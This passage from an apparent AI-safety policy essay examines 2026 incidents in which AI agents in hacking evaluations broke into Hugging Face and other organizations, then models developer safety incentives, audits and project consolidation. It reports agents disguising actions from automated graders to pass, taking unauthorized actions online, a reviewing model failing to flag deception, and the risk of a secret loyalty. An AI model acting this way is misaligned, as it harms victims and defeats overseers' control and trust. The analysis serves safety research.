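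This is modest evidence for the best-shot rule, since a model from a developer with no part in the incident helped the victim. It also shows how the rule can fail, because other developers' policies kept the victim from using stronger models when it needed them. Barten and Martin had argued that the law would restrain defenders more than attackers, and here ordinary terms of use had the same effect.

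Hugging Face advised other organizations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but it did not conclude that developers should drop their safeguards.

Developers can also approve defenders in advance. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face joined OpenAI's trusted access program for cyber defense only after the July attack, so the program did not help it then.

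The outside investigators had far more material than people could read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. They caught no outright lies, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

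### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which led Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that Anthropic began its review and suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July, found three incidents by 24 July, and told the affected organizations on 27 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

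In each incident, a Claude model in a hacking exercise had reached the internet and gained access to a real organization's systems. A partner company's test environment should have been sealed off but was misconfigured. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. PBS dates the earliest incidents to April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover them. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three victims had not noticed anything.

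The first search also missed a set of tests, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records to share with METR. One of them contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the three original incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and that four of the six were against the same organization. At the same rate, a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. Copies of a model may count as one draw from the urn, but each copy meets a different situation. A model that behaves well in nearly every situation can still fail somewhere if its developer runs it often enough.

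Ordinary use should be much safer than these tests, in which developers switch off safeguards and ask models to hack. In preliminary experiments OpenAI ran after the incident, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. No one outside the company has reported repeating these experiments.

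According to Anthropic's first account of its incidents, Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew they had left their exercise. But Claude's mistake cannot fully explain Anthropic's incidents, because the company later acknowledged serious misalignment that its audits had missed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, in which the model had internet access by design rather than by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute, which reported the incident on 4 August, had given Claude Mythos 5 the access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Wijk and colleagues cite the institute's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

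Two leading developers had similar failures within a few months, as we would expect if misalignment is correlated. But the tests were also similar, and they may have brought out the same behavior in models that would otherwise act quite differently. Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers caution that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

Detection came closer to the best-shot rule than anything else in these events, because one organization's careful work and public report led several others to look. Hugging Face publicly reported an intruder, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic's work with METR uncovered the fourth case. This suggests that some break-ins would have stayed hidden for much longer if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

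### A head start for defenders

Developers can also help before an attack by giving defenders early access to a strong model, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* lists Apple, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the organizations with access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it feared people would use it as a weapon. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The hope is that these organizations will repair their software before attackers have a comparable model.

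Defenders keep their head start only while others lack access to the model. The AI Track also reports an allegation that outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in early April. If they did, defenders had little or no lead over those outsiders, even if they had a long lead over everyone else.

Open-weight models also limit how long owners have to make repairs. Hacking ability may reach these models faster or slower than general ability does. If the lag is the same four months or so, and owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, as in the earlier example, one in 16 will still be vulnerable by then. To get that down to one in 100, owners would have to repair half of the remainder every 18 days.

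OpenAI's shared server gives some idea of how fast flaws can be repaired. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of the server, and the next day it reported the first flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. By 28 July, JFrog had published release notes crediting OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026). Three weeks is quick, but it was too slow to protect OpenAI, because the agents had taken control before the first flaw was reported.

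In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, searching for flaws eventually favors the defender. OpenAI was far from that point in July, when its agents took only about a day to find another flaw after it blocked one. The company finally dealt with the problem by removing the server from its research systems and, at first, cutting off all outgoing connections. A laboratory can isolate its own tests this way, but a hospital or a bank can't stay disconnected for long.

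### Why the failures have been survivable

These incidents show that a misbehaving system can break into well-run organizations without causing a catastrophe, at least at the level of capability AI had reached by summer 2026. They don't refute the weakest-link claim, which is about systems able and willing to cause one.

OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing grade. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the automated grader but made little effort to hide from people. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contain some successful disguise, but the examples they found were small and obvious tests. The agents usually wrote their plans in plain view, which let investigators reconstruct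 them.

OpenAI ended the activity by shutting down every copy of the research model, which it had done by 25 July. It could do this because it controlled the computers they ran on. Hugging Face could evict the agents because it still controlled its own passwords and had working computers to rebuild from. A system trying to escape human control would have used its days on the internet to copy itself to other people's machines, and OpenAI could not have shut down every copy on its own.

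None of these incidents pitted one developer's well-aligned model against another's misaligned model of similar strength. Security staff contained the incidents with help from an alert-sorting model and older defenses such as changing credentials. This is encouraging because these defenses already exist and organizations can buy more of them, but we can't use these incidents to estimate d for a time when attackers think much faster than the staff.

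There have also been only six incidents, counting the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's four cases and the one at the AI Security Institute. If each had carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 53% chance that all six ended safely. The true risk was surely far lower, but six good outcomes aren't enough to establish that on their own. Any break-ins that nobody has noticed yet are missing from this count.

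The incidents are least informative about biology, where Barten and Martin thought attackers had the clearest advantage. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials and rebuild its machines within days, and its service carried on, but nobody could do the same for people exposed to a new pathogen.

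## Who underinvests in safety, and how many projects there should be

OpenAI paid nothing for the Hugging Face report that helped it identify its own agents. Safety work often helps competitors in this way, so each developer has a reason to leave it to others. The strength of that reason depends on the aggregation rule.

### What each developer would choose to spend

Varian modeled the problem for computer security. Each agent chooses how much effort, x, to put into keeping a shared system working. It values a working system at v, and each unit of effort costs it c. If the system works with probability P, the agent's payoff is

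Pv − cx

P rises with the total effort, the lowest effort or the highest effort, depending on the rule.

Varian leaves the shape of P open. Suppose each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that P = 1 − e^(−E), where E is the effort that counts under the rule. A developer that has to provide all the safety itself then stops when the risk has fallen to c/v. If developers A and B both have v = 1, A, with c = 0.05, would stop at a 5% risk, and B, with c = 0.1, would stop at 10%. B's cost might be higher because it has fewer safety researchers, or because it loses more by falling behind in the race.

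Under the weakest-link rule, A gains nothing by being more careful than B, so the two will be at most 90% safe. They may also settle at any lower level. For example, if B does nothing, A has no reason to do anything either.

Under the best-shot rule, only one of them pays. When the two are this similar, there are two equilibria, one in which A pays and one in which B pays. Varian concludes that it will be A, the agent with the most to gain relative to its cost. If A pays, both are 95% safe, and the payoffs are 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B. If B pays, both are 90% safe, and the payoffs are 0.90 for A and 0.67 for B. Each would rather the other paid, so in a takeoff they could both still be waiting when the danger arrived. If they both paid, one of them would have wasted its money.

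Extra developers also affect how hard the others try. Suppose each developer's cost is a random number between 0 and 0.2. Under the weakest-link rule, the developer with the highest cost sets the safety level for everyone, and the best level they can sustain averages 87% with two developers and 84% with four. Under the best-shot rule, if the developer with the lowest cost does the safety work, the average rises from 93% with two developers to 96% with four. A reluctant newcomer can therefore make careful developers less careful under the weakest-link rule, which is a separate effect from the newcomer's own chance of failure in the urn argument.

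Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, any number of identical agents can sustain the level of effort that is best for them as a group, but not necessarily for everyone else. If the rest of the world has 99 times as much at stake as the developers do, and each developer's cost is 0.1, the developers will stop at a 10% risk when the best level for everyone would be 0.1%.

### How people play these games

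Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested Hirshleifer's theory of the three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players took turns. When players chose at the same time, they moved only part of the way toward what the theory recommends.

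The good result for the weakest-link rule depends on group size, so it may not carry over to AI, which already has more than three leading developers. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt point out that the result holds in two-player games, but that contributions quickly fall to the minimum in groups of more than three.

In Varian's model, if agents choose in turn and can see earlier choices, the group avoids the worse equilibria, because the first agent can safely choose the highest level that everyone will match. A developer that commits early and publicly to a safety budget could therefore lead others to raise theirs, though only to the level that the most reluctant developer will match.

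Making effort visible can backfire under the best-shot rule, because it lets a developer commit to doing nothing. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund tested this with 126 students in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?* (2002). In each round, two players could buy units of a public good for ten cents each. The first player would buy nine units if alone, and the second would buy eight. If the first player moved first and bought none, a selfish second player would buy eight, leaving the first with $1.14 and the second with $0.35.

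In the last five of 14 rounds, 61% of the best-shot games ended exactly this way. When both players' units were added together, only 17% did. In a third version, the units were added together and the players chose simultaneously. Theory predicted that the first player would buy everything, but this happened 1% of the time.

The best-shot pairs still ended up with about as much of the good as the others, averaging 7.3 units in those last rounds compared with 6.6 and 7.2, but the groups differed in who paid for it. All three groups were far below the 17 units that would have maximized a pair's combined earnings.

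Andreoni and colleagues think people resist an unfair outcome mainly when an alternative is both more equal and better for the player who loses out. Two players can split the effort under the sum rule, but under the best-shot rule two half efforts produce only as much as one. A player who refuses to do all the work therefore has no fairer arrangement to insist on. The same would be true of a well-aligned system that only works if somebody finishes building it.

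Gächter tested Varian's model, in which players contribute in turn, and found evidence that second movers are willing to punish first movers who free ride by contributing nothing. Such punishment is healthy in a game that people will play again, but in a takeoff, a developer that withheld safety work to punish a rival would also endanger itself.

People are usually more generous than economic theory predicts, even without special incentives. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) describes a typical experiment in which four students each receive $5 and can put any of it into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each dollar returns only 50 cents to its contributor, so a selfish player gives nothing, yet groups usually give 40% to 60% of what they have. Companies that answer to investors may be less generous than these students, and they are competing for much more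 money.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

AI safety probably follows neither rule exactly. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, analyzed a family of rules that includes both as extreme cases. If n developers have safety levels x₁ to xₙ and each has equal weight, overall safety is

G = [(1/n) × (x₁ʳ + … + xₙʳ)]^(1/r)

When r is 1, G is the average level, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. As r falls toward minus infinity, low levels count more and G approaches the minimum. As r rises toward infinity, G approaches the maximum.

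The value of a small improvement by developer i is

(1/n) × (xᵢ/G)^(r − 1)

We can apply this to the four hypothetical developers from earlier, with safety levels of 9, 8, 8 and 3. The last three columns show how much overall safety rises per unit of improvement at each kind of developer.

| Rule | Overall safety | Improvement at level 9 | Improvement at level 8 | Improvement at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
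| Weakest link | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r = −5 | 3.9 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1.29 |
| r = −1 | 5.8 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| r = 1 (average) | 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| r = 5 | 7.9 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| Best shot | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A unit of improvement at level 9 is worth 3^(r − 1) times as much as one at level 3. Even when r is −1, which is far from a strict weakest-link rule, a unit of improvement therefore does nine times as much good for the least careful developer, at level 3, as for the most careful one, at level 9.

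Improvements may also cost more at level 9 than at level 3, because the developer at level 3 can copy what others already do, while the one at level 9 may need new research. If each unit of improvement costs three times as much at level 9, money does equal good at either developer when r is 2. It does more good at the most careful developer only if r is above 2, which means the rule has to lean clearly toward best shot.

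These values apply only to small changes. Under the strict best-shot rule, raising a developer from 8 to 8.5 adds nothing, but raising it from 8 to 10 adds a point. Under the weakest-link rule, once the weakest developer has risen from 3 to 8, any further gain requires improving three developers at once.

Incentives change with r. Under the sum rule, a developer that sees others doing more has a reason to do less. Cornes and Hartley found that when r is negative, more effort by others also makes a developer's own effort more productive. If r is negative enough, this effect outweighs the reason to do less, and developers respond to others' safety efforts by increasing their own. But Cornes and Hartley also found that as r falls and the rule approaches the weakest link, players don't typically end up at the best of the weakest-link rule's equilibria.

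Nobody has measured r for AI, and safety levels like these are hard to measure too, but the containment probability d gives another way to decide whom to help. Suppose two equally powerful systems have a 90% and a 50% chance of being well-aligned. Under the earlier formula for two systems, the chance of safety is 0.45 + 0.5d. Raising the careful developer's 90% by ten points adds five points to the chance of safety for any d, while raising the careless developer's 50% by the same amount adds 9 − 8d points, which is 7.4 when d is 0.2 and 2.6 when d is 0.8.

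The two gains are equal at d = 1/2, which is also where a second system of equal quality starts to help. This threshold is the same for any two such developers because the difference between the gains is proportional to (p − q)(1 − 2d), where p and q are the two chances. The result follows from the simple model and is not a published finding, and it ignores any difference in cost.

### Raising the minimum

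If the weakest-link rule is the better guide, the aim is to make the least careful developer more careful or to keep it from building a dangerous system at all. Varian considered how the law could make such a developer more careful. Making each party pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was, does not work under this rule, because a developer that expects full compensation for a failure has no reason to make any effort, and its neglect wastes everyone else's effort.

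Instead, a court can set a standard of due care. A developer that meets it owes nothing if something goes wrong, while one that falls short must pay for the others' losses. For developers A and B, the best standard is a 7.5% risk, halfway between the levels each would choose alone. If A meets it, B does better by meeting it too, because falling short would save B a little money but leave it liable for A's losses as well as its own.

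Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the developer or the legal system. Even a smaller disaster could cost far more than a developer owns. Governments would therefore have to check that developers meet the standard before a system becomes dangerous, for example by requiring a license.

Developers could also pay to improve each other's safety. In a weakest-link game, a rich player can benefit from giving money to a poor one, even if it cares only about itself. Suppose two players have 8.25 and 1.75 units of wealth, and each wants to spend half its wealth on protection. Without aid, the poorer player spends only 0.875, so both get only that much protection. If the richer player gives away 1.58, protection nearly doubles to 1.67. The richer player has less left to spend on itself, but in the standard model its payoff rises by about 14%.

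The aid could be money or help in kind, such as a finished safety tool. Under some conditions, theory predicts that the two work equally well, because a recipient that gets help in kind can cut its own spending by the same amount. Vicary and Sandler showed in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002) that money may be better for both sides if they are equally good at producing protection. A careful AI developer is probably better at producing safety than a careless one, which favors help in kind.

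Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested two kinds of aid, money and help in kind, with 140 students, most of whom could give only one kind. The players started with 8.25 and 1.75 units in some pairs, and with 6.25 and 3.75 in others. The researchers chose the payoffs so that both kinds of aid should have produced the same result, but help in kind produced more protection when the gap was large, and money produced more when it was small. Pairs generally provided too little protection either way. When donors could choose, they preferred to give in kind, even when money would have served them better.

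AI developers' safety budgets may well differ widely. If a developer spends $30 million on safety and receives tools worth $10 million, it can cut its own spending to $20 million and be no safer than before. A developer that spends only $5 million can cut at most that much, so at least half of the tools' value adds to its safety.

Extra money is also riskier in AI than in the experiment, because a developer could spend it on making a misaligned system more powerful. The students could only spend it on themselves, which hurt nobody. A monitoring tool or a team of safety researchers on loan is harder to misuse in that way.

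### Backing the most careful developer

If the best-shot rule is the better guide, the developer most likely to succeed should get the most help. Governments could give it computing power, protect its model from theft, or buy its defensive tools. They could also extend early access to its models, as in Project Glasswing, to hospitals and utilities.

Each developer would prefer someone else to pay, so the best-shot rule needs a provider that benefits enough to pay for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues discuss such providers as a "privileged group", whose members have enough resources and enough to gain to provide a public good whether or not others contribute. A great power might qualify. A country that would lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe should be willing to pay up to $100 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point, even if every other country benefits for free. But Blomquist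 and colleagues also warn that great powers acting alone could set off more racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

Under the weakest-link rule, giving one developer extra computing power could reduce safety if it also makes rivals hurry, because the least careful of them may become more dangerous. A government may also struggle to tell which developer is the most careful, and could support a company that describes its safety work well over one that is more careful but less persuasive.

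Sharing a working alignment method helps under both rules. If it raises each of two developers' chances of success from 80% to 85%, the chance of safety rises from 64% to 72% under the weakest-link rule and from 96% to 98% under the best-shot rule. A government that isn't sure which rule applies could therefore start by paying developers to share well-tested alignment methods.

### Audits, evaluators and voluntary promises

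A law that requires outside audits mainly helps under the weakest-link rule, because it reaches companies that would never have asked for an audit. If four developers have safety levels of 9, 8, 8 and 3, a legal minimum of 6 would affect only the developer at 3. Everyone's safety would double from 3 to 6 under the weakest-link rule, but would stay at 9 under the best-shot rule.

A voluntary accord with the same standard would attract the developers that already meet it. The first three could sign without changing what they do, while the fourth could stay out, or sign and break its promise. An accord can still be useful if companies are unsure what others expect of them. Varian notes that a due-care standard gives people a focal point, an obvious choice among the many possible equilibria. An accord could do the same for developers that are willing to be careful but don't want to be the only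 ones. It could also give legislators a text to make binding later.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company and can examine its systems before release. If only careful companies invite them, they improve the best systems and leave the worst unchanged, which helps when safety is best-shot but not when it is weakest-link. The outside investigators who examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 had the companies' consent, and a more secretive developer could have refused. Requiring every developer to accept evaluators would make this a minimum standard.

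Evaluators could also make safety effort visible, which is the condition for the better equilibrium in the version of Varian's model where players take turns. Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can make racing worse, so evaluators would do more good by publishing how careful each company is than how close it is to the next breakthrough.

All of these checks take time. If a misaligned system is 30 days from being able to attack, and an audit keeps the only well-aligned defender out of use for 60 days, the audit leaves everyone unprotected. Auditors could reduce this danger by examining systems during development, or by approving limited defensive uses first. Under the weakest-link rule, a well-aligned system can't make up for a misaligned one, so the same delay does much less harm.

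National laws also apply only within a country's borders. If the developer at level 3 is abroad, or has published its weights, a domestic standard may slow the careful developers without raising the minimum level of safety.

### One project or several

A government could go further and merge its country's AI projects into one. Hadshar and Davidson examined this for Western countries in *Should there be just one western AGI project*. Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but they consider the question very uncertain and think nobody should be very confident that a merger is a good idea.

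A merger in the West would leave China's projects in place. Suppose three Western developers and one Chinese developer each have a 90% chance of building a well-aligned system. Under the weakest-link rule, merging the Western three raises the chance of safety from 66% to 81%. But Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the merged project's model. If the resulting race lowered each side's chance of success from 90% to 81%, the gain from the merger would disappear.

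A merger might instead reduce racing, because pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to slow down later. Hadshar and Davidson list several things that could prevent this. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment.

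Their main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. With several projects, each company has rivals with the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Competition also forces companies to sell their best systems to the public at reasonable prices. A single project could keep its best system for itself, leaving everyone else much weaker by comparison. It would probably also work more closely with the government, so fewer independent institutions could stand up to either of them.

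That could make a coup easier. The people in charge might give the system a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve them instead of the public. The safety probabilities calculated earlier don't include this danger, because a well-aligned system counts as a success in those calculations however its overseers use it.

A government could try to limit a single project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by restricting its spending on things like lobbying and media investments. Hadshar and Davidson think such limits would be less reliable than competition. Competing companies have to share their products to survive, but a monopoly would do so only as long as the policy lasted, and a very powerful project might be able to ignore the policy.

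These concerns can outweigh better odds of alignment. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of losing control to AI and, if it avoids that, a 15% chance of leading to a permanent dictatorship. With several projects, suppose those chances are 15% and 5%. The chance of either disaster is then 23.5% with a single project and 19.3% with several. But the single project is still the better choice if losing control is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, which is part of why they worry more about power.

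Choosing the number of projects is hardest under the weakest-link rule, because having fewer projects improves the odds of alignment but concentrates power. Under the best-shot rule, having several projects both improves the odds of alignment and spreads power.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt three arguments that AI development will end up in one project whatever anyone chooses. These are that training might become too expensive for more than one project, that the leader might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up, and that the government might take over for national security. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the market and both make money. A government can be heavily involved through contracts without taking over, as it is with defense companies.

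They suggest requiring a leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, so that it can't get too far ahead. They might also require it to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would keep several projects competitive, but it would also give every project, including the least careful, a strong system to start from. The policy is therefore good if the main danger is one company's power, but risky if a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe.

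### Several projects that coordinate

Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the result is a good or bad version of either. Yoshua Bengio's proposal aims for a good version of having several projects. They would remain separate, so that no single project controlled the technology, but they would cooperate instead of racing.

A simple calculation suggests how much the cooperation could improve safety. Suppose a single project has a 90% chance of building a well-aligned system, as does each of three cooperating projects, while each of three racing projects has an 80% chance. If d is 0.7 in every mixed case, the chance of safety is 90% for the single project, 91.8% for the cooperating three and 84.8% for the racing three. With three projects, racing instead of cooperating lowers the chance of safety by seven percentage points, while moving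 from one project to three cooperating ones raises it by less than two.

Cooperation also lowers the value of d at which three projects are safer than one, from about 0.81 to about 0.63. The projects would probably share alignment methods, which would make their failures more correlated, but that matters little in this example. Even if all three always succeeded or failed together, the chance of safety would be 90%, still well above the figure for the racing projects.

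Coordination needs someone to enforce it, because each project could gain by secretly speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring projects to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable system. Such a body could hold back the least careful project without owning a powerful system itself. But whoever controlled it could approve one project and block the others, so it would need members with different interests and rules that no single government or company could change.
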